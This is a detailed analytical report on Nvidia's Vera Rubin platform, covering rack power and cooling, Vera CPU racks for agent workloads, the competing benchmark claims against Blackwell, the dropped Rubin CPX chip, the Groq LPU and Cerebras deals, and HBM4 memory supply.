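Nvidia removed the cables, hoses and fans from inside the compute trays. Huang said in January that this cut assembly time from two hours to five minutes per tray, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia CEO confirms Vera Rubin NVL72 is now in production*. The trays should also be more reliable, because they have fewer connectors to work loose and no fans to wear out. The word "cableless" applies only to the trays, since thousands of copper cables at the back of the rack still carry the NVLink traffic between them.

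The cooling liquid can enter the rack at up to 45°C. In most climates the outside air stays well below that temperature, so the liquid can release heat into the air through outdoor radiators. Many sites can therefore save energy by doing without chillers, which are large refrigeration machines.

Repairs and tests should also interrupt work less often. Technicians can replace trays while the rest of the rack is running, and the GPUs can test themselves during normal work. Nvidia's first version of these tests took a group of GPUs out of service for hours.

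A 100-megawatt data center can hold 40,000 Rubin GPUs, according to Nvidia's table, which does not list the power of a rack. That works out to 2.5 kilowatts per GPU, or 180 kilowatts for the 72 in a rack. If the 100 megawatts covers the whole site, the 180 kilowatts includes the rack's share of the cooling and networking.

The estimate assumes that the site uses Nvidia's power-management system. Data centers normally reserve enough power for every rack to reach its maximum at once, which rarely happens. Nvidia's software sets limits for the whole site and moves power to the racks that need it, so the owner can install more racks. The racks also store some energy to smooth out sudden changes in demand, which Nvidia says lowers peak power during training by 13%. Nvidia said in March that its power management lets a site hold 30% more equipment, and in August that it allows up to 40% more GPUs.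 If the figure of 40,000 GPUs already includes the full 40%, a site without these measures would hold about 28,600 and would have to allow about 250 kilowatts for every 72 GPUs. A planner might therefore expect 180 to 250 kilowatts per rack, less than half of the 600 that Huang gave for Kyber.

### Racks of Vera CPUs

Nvidia's racks of 256 Vera CPUs have 32 trays with eight CPUs each, according to The Next Platform. Each rack has 22,528 CPU cores, about seven times as many as an NVL72 rack. At Nvidia's maximum of 1.5 terabytes of memory per CPU, a rack could have up to 384 terabytes. The Next Platform's figure of 512 terabytes would require 2 terabytes per CPU.

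The main reason to buy such a rack is the growing use of AI agents, which are models that carry out a task in many steps and use other software along the way. A coding agent, for example, changes a program, runs its tests, reads the error messages and tries again. Each use of outside software is a tool call. The model runs on GPUs, but the tests, database searches and web browsers it uses are ordinary programs that run on CPUs. Nvidia says an agent can take thousands of these steps in one task.

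Training agents needs CPUs too. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, and the training process strengthens whatever led to success. Each attempt needs software to check the result and a separate environment, such as a copy of an operating system with a faulty program to repair. If each environment needed one core, a Vera rack could run more than 22,000 at once. The CPUs in an NVL72 rack provide only 44 cores per GPU, and they also have to supply the GPUs with work.

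The speed of each core matters as well as the number of cores, because an agent usually cannot take its next step until the tool has finished. Nvidia says that Vera is 50% faster than "traditional CPUs" and twice as efficient, but it did not name those CPUs in its announcement. Even if the claim is right, the benefit depends on how much of a task's time is spent waiting for tools. If an agent spends ten minutes running its model and five minutes waiting for tools, a CPU that is 50% faster would cut the wait to three minutes and 20 seconds, and the whole task would take 11% less time.

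Meta is to be an early customer for the CPU racks, according to The Next Platform. Nvidia faces more competition in CPUs than in GPUs, since Intel and AMD processors can run the same kinds of tools. Many of those tools were written for Intel and AMD processors, so a customer may have to rebuild and test them before using them on Vera.

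## How much better is Rubin than Blackwell?

Published figures for Rubin's lead over Blackwell range from less than 2 times to more than 30. Most of them can be true at once because they differ in what they measure (peak speed or output on a real model), whether they count output per GPU or per megawatt, and whether Blackwell runs its 2025 software or newer versions. The lead depends most on how fast each user receives an answer. At ordinary speeds, a Vera Rubin rack produces roughly twice as many tokens per megawatt as the best Blackwell rack. The multiples of 10 and 30 come from much higher speeds, which Blackwell can deliver to only a few users at a time.

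### The hardware on its own

The GB200 NVL72 rack uses the original Blackwell GPU, the B200, and the GB300 NVL72 uses the B300, also called Blackwell Ultra. The B200's compute and bandwidth figures below come from a comparison by CoreWeave, which rents out Nvidia GPUs, and the B300's FP4 speed comes from Nvidia.

| Per GPU | B200 | B300 | Rubin | Rubin ÷ B200 | Rubin ÷ B300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
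| FP4, dense | 10 petaflops | 15 petaflops | 35 petaflops | 3.5 | 2.3 |
| FP8, dense | 5 petaflops | 5 petaflops | 17.5 petaflops | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Memory | 186 GB | 288 GB | 288 GB | 1.5 | 1 |
| Memory bandwidth | 8 TB/s | 8 TB/s | 19.2 TB/s | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| NVLink | 1.8 TB/s | 1.8 TB/s | 3 TB/s | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| Maximum power | 1,200 W | 1,400 W | 2,300 W (reported) | 1.9 | 1.6 |

Using Nvidia's sparse figure of 50 petaflops would raise the FP4 ratios to 5 and 3.3. The memory bandwidth ratio was 2.8 in July, when SemiAnalysis's *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72* (Ibarra, Shan and Nishball, 2026) compared the chips. The ratio fell to 2.4 when Nvidia revised Rubin's specifications in October.

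The power row is the least certain. The 2,300-watt figure comes from Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly boosts Vera Rubin performance*, which covered a reported increase of 500 watts. If that figure is right, Rubin does only 1.8 times as many dense FP4 operations per watt as the B200 and 1.4 times as many as the B300, so peak arithmetic cannot explain a tenfold gain per megawatt.

### Throughput against speed

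"Tokens per megawatt" is short for tokens per second for each megawatt of power. A language model running on a rack generates tokens in rounds, with one token for each user in a group per round. A larger group raises the total output because one reading of the model's parameters serves more users. But each round takes longer, so each user's answer arrives more slowly.

An operator can therefore trade total output for speed. Benchmarks plot this tradeoff as a curve, with tokens per second per user on the horizontal axis and tokens per second per megawatt on the vertical axis. The curve falls to the right and stops at the highest speed the system can reach.

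A simplified example shows what this does to comparisons. Suppose that each round takes some fixed time, plus a little more for each user:

time per round = fixed time + users × time per user

total tokens per second = users ÷ time per round

Suppose each round on an old system takes 5 milliseconds plus 0.05 milliseconds per user. A new system halves both times and draws the same power. To give each user 100 tokens per second, a round can last at most 10 milliseconds, which is enough for 100 users on the old system and 300 on the new one.

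| Tokens per second per user | Old system, total | New system, total | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 15,000 | 35,000 | 2.3 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 30,000 | 3 |
| 160 | 4,000 | 24,000 | 6 |
| 190 | 1,000 | 21,000 | 21 |
| 200 | 0 | 20,000 | No limit |

The new system is exactly twice as fast at everything, but at 190 tokens per second it can serve 21 times as many users, because the fixed time leaves the old system able to serve only about five. Depending on the speed chosen for the comparison, the ratio can be almost anything above 2.

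In real systems, much of the fixed time goes to communication. Many large models are mixture-of-experts models, whose layers each contain many small networks, called experts. Each token uses only a few of them. DeepSeek R1, an open model that several of these tests use, sends each token to 8 of 256 experts. The experts are on different GPUs, so every layer has to send tokens out and collect the results. SemiAnalysis' *GB200 NVL72 vs B200 on DeepSeek R1 670B* counts about 120 such exchanges per round. At 150 tokens per second, if each round yields one token per user, that leaves about 56 microseconds for each exchange and the arithmetic before the next one. The same analysis finds that the network is the main limit between roughly 75 and 175 tokens per second per user, so a faster NVLink should help most in that range.

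### Ten times the tokens per megawatt

Nvidia's launch claims and the later measurements were based on different conditions. The table omits a further claim of 35 times the throughput per megawatt, a figure that depends on adding racks of Groq LPUs.

| | One-tenth the cost per token | One-fourth the GPUs for training | 10 times the tokens per megawatt | 30 times the tokens per megawatt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
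| Who and when | Nvidia, at launch | Nvidia, at launch | CoreWeave, July 2026 | Nvidia, August 2026 |
| Model | Kimi K2 Thinking | Mixture of experts, 10 trillion parameters | DeepSeek R1 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
| Number format | Not stated | Not stated | FP4 | Not stated |
| Text length, in tokens | 32,000 in, 8,000 out | 100 trillion for training | 8,000 in, 1,000 out | About 142,000 in, on average |
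| Speed per user | "Highly interactive" | Does not apply | About 150 tokens/s | 160 tokens/s |
| Baseline | GB200 | GB200 | GB200 | GB300 |
| Software | Not stated | Not stated | TensorRT-LLM and Dynamo; 2025 results for GB200 | Version not stated |
| Evidence | "Subject to change" | Projection | Measurement | Measurement, awaiting review |

Nvidia also claims up to ten times the tokens per megawatt under the conditions in the first column. Buck repeated the tenfold figure in Washington on December 1, 2026, comparing Vera Rubin with Grace Blackwell, but 陈 does not report which model, speed or software version it applies to. The closest public measurement is CoreWeave's.

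CoreWeave ran DeepSeek R1 on a GB200 rack and a Vera Rubin rack with the main techniques for speeding up inference turned on. These included multi-token prediction, in which the model drafts several tokens at once and then checks them, and separate groups of GPUs for prefill (reading the prompt) and decode (writing the answer). At about 150 tokens per second per user, Vera Rubin produced ten times as many tokens per megawatt as the GB200. CoreWeave puts the GB200 at 80,000 tokens per second per megawatt at that speed, which implies about 800,000 for Vera Rubin.

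The GB200 result dated from 2025, and Blackwell's software has improved a lot since. SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia doubles down on AI factories* (2026) reports that optimization raised the GB200's throughput per megawatt more than fourfold in three months. Ibarra and colleagues therefore compared CoreWeave's Rubin results with July 2026 Blackwell results from InferenceX, SemiAnalysis's open benchmark. They adjusted their own data to include prefill GPUs in the power count, as CoreWeave had.

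Rubin's throughput per megawatt was about 2 times that of a GB300 running current software at speeds up to 100 tokens per second per user. The lead grew to about 4 times at 200, then narrowed before jumping to 5.4 times at 300. Ibarra and colleagues attribute the jump to the GB300 being at the last barely usable point on its curve. Rubin produced 96,446 tokens per second per megawatt at that speed, so the GB300 must have produced about 18,000. At 350 tokens per second per user, Rubin produced 70,703, and neither Blackwell rack could run the test.

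Rubin's tenfold lead appears only against the GB200's 2025 results, at speeds near 150 tokens per second. Against those results, the lead was less than threefold at low speeds and about sixfold at 200 tokens per second. The newer baseline is more useful to a buyer choosing between racks. The older one is a fairer comparison of two products early in their lives, since Rubin's software should improve too.

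However, Rubin's performance may improve less over time than Blackwell's did. Blackwell could not run Hopper's kernels, the small programs that do the heavy arithmetic on a GPU, so engineers had to write new ones. Rubin can run Blackwell's kernels, so its first results already benefit from some of the tuning done for Blackwell.

CoreWeave's test also didn't use some of Rubin's features. One lets the chip store each parameter as a 3-bit code that selects one of eight values from a small table. Kimi K3, an open model with 2.8 trillion parameters, would take up about 1,094 gigabytes this way, compared with about 1,488 in a common 4-bit format. With few users, decode speed depends mostly on how quickly the GPU can read the parameters, so the smaller format could increase it by up to 36%. The answers will stay as accurate only if engineers choose the eight values well.

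Rubin saves less on cost than on power, because it costs more to run. Ibarra and colleagues estimate an owner's total cost per GPU-hour at $3.57 for Rubin, $2.36 for the GB300 and $1.84 for the GB200. Compared with the GB200 on current software, Rubin's tokens were about 1.5 times cheaper at speeds up to 100 tokens per second and 3 times cheaper from 200 to 250. Even compared with the 2025 results, they were at most nearly 8 times cheaper, short of the tenfold saving Nvidia claims for a different model and longer texts.

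CoreWeave used an engineering sample of the rack, and SemiAnalysis did not verify the results. The test may also have understated Rubin's lead. It used DeepSeek R1, which has 671 billion parameters and is small by 2026 standards, and each request was a single short exchange. Larger models and longer conversations should make more use of Rubin's memory.

### Thirty times on coding agents

AgentX, another SemiAnalysis benchmark, tests longer conversations. The average input is about 142,000 tokens, according to Buck's September talk, nearly 18 times as long as in CoreWeave's test. AgentX replays recorded sessions of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, including the pauses while the agent waited for its tools. The text grows with each turn, so the results also depend on how well a system uses its key-value cache. The benchmark varies the number of simultaneous sessions to trace the throughput-speed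 curve.

*Up to 30x More Work Per Watt* (Koparkar, 2026) reports that Rubin delivered up to 30 times the throughput per megawatt of the GB300. Nvidia measured this by running AgentX with DeepSeek V4 Pro, a 1.6-trillion-parameter model, at 160 tokens per second per user. SemiAnalysis had not yet reviewed the result. The measurement excluded the Vera CPU's speed at running tools, so faster tool execution cannot account for the gain.

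The 30-times lead is more surprising than CoreWeave's 10 because it is measured against the newer Blackwell rack, the GB300. Rubin's ability to handle long texts may explain part of it, but no hardware ratio comes close to 30. The most likely reason is that the GB300 has little throughput left at 160 tokens per second with such long inputs. In the talk that Andy730 published, Buck said the lead reaches 60 times at some points on the curve. Such a large change with the chosen speed is consistent with the GB300 being near the limit of its range. An operator who wants fast agents on this model would still benefit, because slower service is not a substitute for them.

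Nvidia claims up to 35 times lower cost per token on the same test. This figure is harder to explain because it exceeds the gain in power efficiency, even though Rubin costs more per hour. On DeepSeek R1, SemiAnalysis found a smaller gain in cost than in power efficiency. Nvidia's maximum gains in cost and power efficiency may occur at different speeds, or Nvidia may assume different costs.

Multiplying such figures across generations is also a mistake, because each maximum may occur at a different speed. Nvidia reports that the GB300 has up to 15 times the throughput per megawatt of the Hopper-based H200 on the same model, but this does not mean that Rubin is 450 (15 × 30) times better than Hopper.

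### What MLPerf measured

MLPerf is a set of tests managed by MLCommons, a consortium of companies and universities. MLCommons sets the model, the minimum accuracy and the maximum delay. Nvidia ran the Vera Rubin tests itself, but under these rules. The rack first appeared in the September 2026 inference round as a "preview" entry, with results for DeepSeek R1 and for Qwen3-VL, a model that reads images as well as text.

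The table shows Nvidia's listed totals divided by the number of GPUs. Output is in tokens per second for DeepSeek R1 and queries per second for Qwen3-VL.

| Test | Time limit | GB300, per GPU | Rubin, per GPU | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, offline | None | 9,393 | 16,435 | 1.7 |
| DeepSeek R1, server | 80 ms per token | 7,042 | 16,332 | 2.3 |
| DeepSeek R1, interactive | 15 ms per token | 3,612 | 9,066 | 2.5 |
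| Qwen3-VL, offline | None | 18.1 | 33.2 | 1.8 |
| Qwen3-VL, server | 12 s per query | 16.8 | 32.3 | 1.9 |
| Qwen3-VL, interactive | 1.5 s per query | 4.8 | 18.2 | 3.7 |

Rubin's lead grows as the time limit tightens. On Qwen3-VL, cutting the limit from 12 seconds to 1.5 reduced the GB300's throughput by 71% and Rubin's by 44%, which nearly doubled Rubin's throughput relative to the GB300's. Nvidia's *MLPerf Benchmarks* leads with the largest result, "up to 3.7x". Even the strictest DeepSeek limit, 15 milliseconds per token, requires only about 67 tokens per second per user. That is less than half the speed at which the tenfold and thirtyfold gains are claimed, so the smaller MLPerf gains do not contradict those claims.

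These gains are per GPU, and a Rubin GPU uses more power than a Blackwell GPU. If both ran at their maximum power, a 2.5x gain per GPU would be about 1.5x per watt.

MLPerf results also show how much an old baseline can inflate a comparison. In September 2025, the GB300 produced 2,907 tokens per second per GPU on the DeepSeek server test, according to Nvidia. Rubin's 2026 result is 5.6 times that, but only 2.3 times what the GB300 achieved a year later. Most of the GB300's improvement came early. By April 2026, Nvidia was reporting that the cloud company Nebius had achieved up to 2.7 times the GB300's first result.

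Cloud companies have added few other measurements. According to Nvidia, Google Cloud claims the same "up to 10x" for its Vera Rubin service. The cloud company DeepInfra designed its own test, but the test compared the Vera CPU with other CPUs and did not measure Rubin.

### Training

Nvidia's main training projection is that Vera Rubin needs a quarter as many GPUs as the GB200 to train a 10-trillion-parameter model in a month. That is plausible but slightly optimistic, since Rubin's peak speed is 3.5 times the B200's in either FP4 or FP8. To achieve a fourfold reduction, Rubin would also have to run closer to its peak speed than Blackwell does, or train in FP4 where Blackwell uses FP8. Rubin's peak FP4 speed is only 2.3 times the B300's, so the reduction in GPUs would probably be smaller compared with that chip.

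MLPerf's training tests measure how long a system takes to train a model to a set quality. In the June 2026 round, Nvidia entered only Blackwell racks. At equal scale, the GB300 was up to 1.6 times as fast as the GB200, close to its 1.5-fold advantage in peak FP4 speed. If training speed again rose in line with peak FP4 speed, Rubin would be about 2.3 times as fast as the GB300, but one earlier comparison is weak evidence that it will.

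Early users have not provided the missing performance data. Ineffable Intelligence, a London startup that trains systems by reinforcement learning, was testing its software on Vera Rubin by July. Its cofounder Lasse Espeholt praised how quickly the team got started but gave no training speeds.

The inference results are partly relevant to reinforcement learning, because generating the model's attempts is inference. Futurum Group's *NVIDIA Aims Vera Rubin at Agentic Post-Training With Proven CoreWeave Results* makes this argument using Nvidia's cost estimates. A run that generates 20 billion tokens would cost about $84,000 on Hopper, at $4.20 per million tokens, and $2,400 on the GB300, at $0.12. Futurum treats these numbers as illustrative.

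Rubin may not bring a further tenfold saving. No one is waiting for the attempts, so a laboratory can run them in large batches at low speed, where Rubin's measured lead per megawatt is closer to 2 times. The lead could be larger when a few long attempts hold up the next training step, because speed then matters more.

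## Why did Nvidia announce a chip for reading prompts and then turn to Groq?

In September 2025, Nvidia announced Rubin CPX, a GPU for prefill (reading the prompt). Three months later, it agreed to pay about $20 billion for technology from Groq, whose chips are best at decode (writing the answer). By March 2026, CPX was missing from the roadmap and Groq's chip had its own rack. Prefill and decode need such different hardware that a chip specialized for one is usually poor at the other.

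### Why prefill needs arithmetic and decode needs bandwidth

A GPU has to move a model's parameters from memory to its arithmetic circuits before it can use them. Either step can set the pace, depending on how many operations the GPU does for each byte it reads. A Rubin GPU does 35 petaflops in dense FP4 and reads 19.2 terabytes per second, so the two are in balance at:

35,000 trillion operations ÷ 19.2 trillion bytes ≈ 1,800 operations per byte

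With fewer operations per byte, the circuits wait for the memory. With more, the memory waits for the circuits.

An FP4 parameter takes half a byte, and each token needs about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Each token therefore adds four operations for every byte read. In prefill, the whole prompt is already known, so the GPU can read a parameter once and apply it to every token. An 8,000-token prompt gives 32,000 operations per byte. In decode, the model needs each token before it can start on the next, so reading the parameters once yields only one token per user, or four operations per byte for each user.

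The table applies this to a model with 100 billion parameters, which takes up 50 gigabytes, on one Rubin GPU running at its peak rates.

| | Operations per byte | Time to read parameters | Time to calculate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefill, 8,000-token prompt | 32,000 | 2.6 ms | 46 ms |
| Decode, 1 user | 4 | 2.6 ms | 0.006 ms |
| Decode, 100 users | 400 | 2.6 ms | 0.6 ms |

In prefill, the memory is busy about 6% of the time. In decode for a single user, the arithmetic circuits are busy about 0.2% of the time. Decode would need about 460 simultaneous users to keep the memory and the arithmetic circuits equally busy.

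Mixture-of-experts models need even larger groups. With 460 users, each of DeepSeek R1's 256 experts receives only about 14 tokens per round on average.

The example also leaves out attention, the part of the model that relates each token to earlier ones. Attention reads the key-value cache, and every user has a separate cache. If each cache were one gigabyte, 100 users would add 100 gigabytes to the 50 that the GPU already reads per round, and the reading time would triple. Because of this, Patel and colleagues note, larger groups barely improve a GPU's efficiency at attention. Larger groups help more with the feed-forward layers, the other main part of the model. In a mixture-of-experts model, these layers are the experts.

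### Rubin CPX

HBM is expensive and scarce, and the first row of the table shows that a GPU doing prefill hardly uses its bandwidth. So Nvidia gave CPX 128 gigabytes of GDDR7, a slower and cheaper memory common in gaming graphics cards. The chip has one die instead of Rubin's two, and its peak FP4 rate is 30 petaflops, compared with the 50 that Nvidia gives for a Rubin package.

Nvidia planned to sell CPX mainly in a combined rack, the Vera Rubin NVL144 CPX, with 8 exaflops of FP4 performance and 100 terabytes of fast memory, according to Nvidia (2025). The rack's usual 72 Rubin packages provide 3.6 exaflops, and its 144 CPX chips add about 4.3. DC Post MEA's *Nvidia Launches Rubin CPX GPU For Massive-Context Inference* reported that customers who already had a Vera Rubin rack could buy a separate tray of CPX chips.

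The combined rack's memory bandwidth was to be 1.7 petabytes per second, hardly more than the 1.6 that Nvidia later listed for a Vera Rubin rack without CPX. The extra chips would have more than doubled the rack's computing speed while adding little bandwidth, as expected of hardware for prefill. Nvidia also advertised 7.5 times the AI performance of a GB300 rack, but that ratio overstates the gain because it compares Rubin's sparse FP4 rate with Blackwell Ultra's dense one.

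Nvidia intended the chip for programming assistants that read more than 100,000 lines of code and for models that generate high-definition video, both of which can involve over a million tokens. According to TechRepublic's *Nvidia Unveils Rubin CPX, First in a New Class of AI GPUs*, it was due to become available in late 2026. The coding company Cursor and the video company Runway were among those exploring the chip.

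Nvidia claimed that every $100 million invested in the system could bring in $5 billion in token revenue. That figure doesn't subtract the cost of electricity, buildings and staff. It also depends on the price of tokens, which would probably fall if many companies could earn fifty times their investment.

The Next Platform pointed out that CPX did not appear on the roadmap Nvidia showed in March 2026. CPX is also absent from the five rack types that Tom's Hardware lists in Nvidia's template for a small cluster. In August, Nvidia (2026) was still describing the Vera Rubin platform as seven chips and five racks. By early December, Nvidia had apparently neither launched CPX nor publicly canceled it.

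### Groq's chip

Nvidia licensed Groq's technology rather than buying the company, and hired most of its staff, including its founder, Jonathan Ross, and its president, Sunny Madra. Patel and colleagues call the deal an acquisition in all but legal form and doubt that competition authorities would have approved a real one, given Nvidia's market share. The license also gave Nvidia the technology immediately, and the company presented a complete rack less than four months later. What remains of Groq runs an inference cloud and plans to be an early customer for that rack.

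Groq designed the chip, called the LP30 or Groq 3 LPU, without Nvidia's help. It is Groq's third generation but the second to reach the market. Groq never sold its second-generation chip because the links between chips could not run at the advertised speed.

The LP30 keeps its data in SRAM, memory built into the processor die. SRAM is very fast but takes up a lot of silicon. The LP30 is close to the reticle limit, and SRAM fills much of its area, yet the chip holds only 500 megabytes. A Rubin package has 576 times as much memory, but Nvidia lists the LP30's memory bandwidth at 150 terabytes per second, nearly eight times Rubin's.

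The LP30 can do 1.2 petaflops in FP8, so its balance point is only eight operations per byte. An FP8 parameter takes up one byte, so each token adds two operations per byte. Four users are therefore enough to keep an LP30's arithmetic circuits busy, while a Rubin GPU needs about 460 in either FP8 or FP4. This is why LPUs can serve a few users very quickly without leaving most of their arithmetic circuits idle.

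The LP30 also avoids small delays that are hard to remove from a GPU. Groq's compiler, the software that translates a model into instructions for the chip, works out in advance when each piece of data will move, so the chips do not have to stop and check whether it has arrived.

Supply was probably another reason Nvidia turned to Groq. Samsung makes the LP30 on a 4-nanometer process, and the chip needs neither HBM nor advanced packaging. Patel and colleagues argue that Nvidia can therefore produce LPUs without using any of its limited supply of HBM or TSMC 3-nanometer wafers. The LP35, planned for 2027, stays with Samsung and mainly adds support for FP4. The advantage may be temporary, though, because they expect the LP40, due with Feynman, to move to TSMC.

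### How LPUs and GPUs share the work

Nvidia sells the LP30 in the Groq 3 LPX rack, which holds 256 of them. The LPX figures below come from The Next Platform.

| | LPX rack | Vera Rubin NVL72 rack |
|---|---|---|
| Processors | 256 LP30 | 72 Rubin GPUs |
| Memory on or beside the processors | 128 GB of SRAM | 20.7 TB of HBM4 |
| Memory bandwidth | 40 PB/s | 1.4 PB/s |
| FP8, dense for Rubin | 0.315 exaflops | 1.26 exaflops |

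The LPX rack has almost 30 times the bandwidth but less than 1% of the memory. Its 256 chips together hold less than half as much as one Rubin package. At 8 bits per parameter, DeepSeek R1 would need six LPX racks for its parameters alone, with little room left for users' caches. Patel and colleagues conclude that LPUs by themselves are too expensive for serving tokens in bulk, although some customers will pay much more for speed.

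Nvidia's answer is to use LPX racks together with Vera Rubin racks, and it describes three ways to do this. The simplest is to run prefill on the GPUs and all of decode on the LPUs. The LPX trays can then hold the key-value cache in their ordinary, slower memory.

In the second arrangement, attention-FFN disaggregation, the GPUs and LPUs share decode. For each new token, the GPUs run a layer's attention because they have room for the key-value cache. They send the result over Ethernet to the LPUs that hold the chosen experts. The LPUs run the feed-forward part of the layer and return the output, and the GPUs begin the next layer. While the LPUs work on one group of users, the GPUs can work on another, so neither has to sit idle.

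Moving the experts off the GPUs also frees HBM to hold more users' caches. With more users, each expert gets more tokens, so the expert hardware works more efficiently too.

The weak point is the constant traffic between the racks. For DeepSeek R1, 56 microseconds are available per exchange at 150 tokens per second, but that would fall to about 8 microseconds at 1,000 tokens per second.

A third option, speculative decoding, is similar to multi-token prediction, but a separate small model on the LPUs drafts the tokens and the main model on the GPUs checks them. GPUs have spare arithmetic capacity during decode, so checking a few tokens takes hardly longer than producing one. Patel and colleagues say the technique usually adds 1.5 to 2 tokens per round, depending on how often the draft is right.

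The best public evidence of LPX's speed is a test by Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models and hardware. It measured a median of 3,431 output tokens per second on Gemma 4 31B with 100,000 tokens of context. At that rate, a 1,000-token answer takes about 0.3 seconds. Nvidia calls this the fastest recorded result for the model. Gemma's 31 billion parameters would fill about a quarter of the rack's SRAM at 8 bits each. A much larger model would have to run across several LPX racks or share the work with GPUs, and the extra communication could slow it down. The test measured speed, so it does not confirm Nvidia's claim that adding LPUs raises throughput per megawatt up to 35 times.

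### Did LPX ship on time?

In March 2026, Patel and colleagues expected LPX to ship in the third quarter. Buck said only that it would be available in the second half of the year, according to CRN's *Nvidia Puts Groq LPU, Vera CPU And Bluefield-4 DPU*. Nvidia announced on August 24 that LPX was in full production but did not mention deliveries. Wheatley (2026) reported in *Nvidia's dedicated inference accelerator Groq 3 LPX enters full production* that Nebius was the first customer to commit to LPX. At that point, Nebius only planned to offer the service.

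Nvidia therefore met a production milestone in the third quarter, but no clear public evidence shows that customers received racks by the end of September. In the headline points of its November results, Nvidia said that Vera Rubin NVL72 "has shipped" but made no such claim for LPX.

"Full production" is especially weak evidence here because Nvidia used the phrase in both March and August. In March, Buck told reporters that all seven of the platform's chips, including the LP30, were in full production. The August announcement may have referred to the whole rack. Patel and colleagues had expected Nvidia to redesign the tray before shipping, to hold 16 chips instead of the eight displayed in March.

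### The agreement with Cerebras

On December 1, 2026, Nvidia announced a partnership with Cerebras, a competitor that also builds very fast chips for decode. Cerebras makes each processor from a whole wafer, which leaves room for a lot of on-chip memory. The first joint system uses Nvidia's GB300 NVL72 racks for prefill and Cerebras's CS-3 machines for decode. Nvidia's Dynamo software schedules the work, and Cerebras's KVPortal transfers the key-value cache between the machines (Peddie, 2026, *Cerebras and Nvidia split the inference job*).

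This is simpler than splitting every layer between GPUs and LPUs. The GPUs can send the cache for a prompt once, and the Cerebras system then generates the answer by itself. The network has to carry a large block of data, but it doesn't have to respond within microseconds for every layer.

Nvidia said that it and Cerebras have begun installing the system in customers' data centers, and that Cerebras plans to offer it in its own cloud before the end of 2026. For 2027, they plan to combine Vera Rubin racks with the next two Cerebras systems, the CS-4 and CS-5. They are also considering using NVLink Fusion to connect their hardware. They did not disclose financial terms, according to The News International's *NVIDIA and Cerebras team up on disaggregated AI inference for agents* (2026).

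One likely reason for Nvidia to support a rival to its own LPX racks is that the deal lets it sell GPUs for prefill even to customers who prefer Cerebras for decode. 박 (2026), in *엔비디아, 'AI칩 경쟁사' 세레브라스와도 동맹*, similarly interprets the deal as an attempt to strengthen Nvidia's position in inference by working with competitors. Nvidia may also expect more demand for fast decode than LPX can meet, but neither company has said so.

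### Was CPX dropped or postponed?

Nvidia may have dropped CPX because the bottleneck moved to decode. The growth of AI agents supports this explanation. An agent may have 140,000 tokens of history, but if the system has kept the key-value cache, only the new tokens need prefill. Suppose a tool returns 2,000 new tokens and the agent then writes 1,000. For the 100-billion-parameter model in the earlier example, the prefill arithmetic, excluding attention, would take about 11 milliseconds at peak speed. Writing the reply at 100 tokens per second would take ten seconds, so faster prefill would barely shorten the wait.

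However, CPX was mainly meant to make prefill cheaper, and prefill can use a lot of GPU time even when users hardly notice the delay. In its August announcement, Nvidia still described processing large contexts and generating tokens quickly as separate challenges. LPX addresses only the second, so the Groq deal did not make CPX redundant. The Next Platform thought it was too early to rule out CPX and suggested that Nvidia might one day pair it with LPUs, without standard Rubin GPUs.

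Manufacturing limits may explain more of the switch. CPX belongs to the Rubin family and would presumably need the same 3-nanometer TSMC wafers as the main Rubin GPU. If wafers are the tightest limit, each CPX chip uses silicon that could have gone to the main GPU, which can handle training, prefill and decode. The LP30 does not compete with the main GPU for wafers. If HBM were the tighter limit, CPX would look better, because Nvidia could build more CPX chips without using any HBM.

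Standard GPUs are also more flexible than CPX chips. The design that Nvidia and Cerebras offer lets operators switch GPUs between prefill and other work as demand changes. CPX chips would be harder to reassign because their slow memory makes them a poor choice for decode.

Nvidia has probably dropped the chip from the Rubin generation. It has assigned prefill to Vera Rubin racks, both alongside LPX and in its 2027 plans with Cerebras, and the customers and servers for a chip due within weeks would normally be public by now. Nvidia could still return to the idea in a later generation, because a GPU with HBM leaves most of its memory bandwidth unused during prefill.

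## How does HBM4 work, and who can supply it?

Every Rubin GPU needs eight stacks of HBM4, and only three companies make them: SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea, and Micron in the United States. The two Korean companies have settled the prices and volumes of the HBM they will sell in 2027, and both expect memory to stay scarce after that. Nvidia is reportedly planning for shorter stacks, which would let it build more GPUs from the same amount of memory.

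### Inside a stack

An HBM4 stack is a pile of memory dies on top of a base die. The memory dies are DRAM, the standard working memory of computers. Thin vertical wires called through-silicon vias run through the dies and connect every layer to the base die, which passes data to and from the GPU.

The HBM4 standard from JEDEC, the industry body for memory, allows stacks of 4, 8, 12 or 16 memory dies, with 24 or 32 gigabits per die. Rubin's 36-gigabyte stacks match twelve 24-gigabit (3-gigabyte) dies. The data connection is 2,048 bits wide, twice as wide as in HBM3E, the memory in Blackwell Ultra. It has 32 independent channels, so the GPU can read from many parts of the stack at once. An 8-die stack has the same connection width as a 12-die stack, so using fewer dies reduces capacity but not bandwidth.

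Memory makers used to produce base dies with their DRAM processes. Those processes pack storage cells densely, but their transistors are slow for a die that has to drive 2,048 data lines at about ten billion bits per second each. Logic processes, which are used to make processors, produce faster transistors that need less power. Samsung makes its HBM4 base die on its own 4-nanometer logic process, and SK Hynix buys its base dies from TSMC. Logic processes also leave room for custom circuits. For example, Nvidia plans a custom base die that should outperform standard HBM4E, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia custom 'NVHBM' promises 30% higher bandwidth, 15% lower power*.

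### How fast the memory has to run

Each data line ends in a pin, and the speed of the pins determines Rubin's memory bandwidth:

bandwidth = 8 stacks × 2,048 bits × speed per pin ÷ 8 bits per byte

The eight stacks and the eight bits in a byte cancel out, so each gigabit per second (Gb/s) of pin speed gives the GPU about 2.05 terabytes per second of memory bandwidth. The table applies this ratio to Nvidia's successive figures and to the JEDEC standard.

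| | Rubin's bandwidth | Speed per pin | Compared with the standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| First announcement, March 2025 | 13 TB/s | 6.4 Gb/s | 20% lower |
| JEDEC standard, April 2025 | 16.4 TB/s | 8 Gb/s | – |
| Nvidia's target, September 2025 | 20.5 TB/s | 10 Gb/s | 25% higher |
| Nvidia's target, January 2026 | 22 TB/s | 10.7 Gb/s | 34% higher |
| Current specification | 19.2 TB/s | 9.4 Gb/s | 17% higher |

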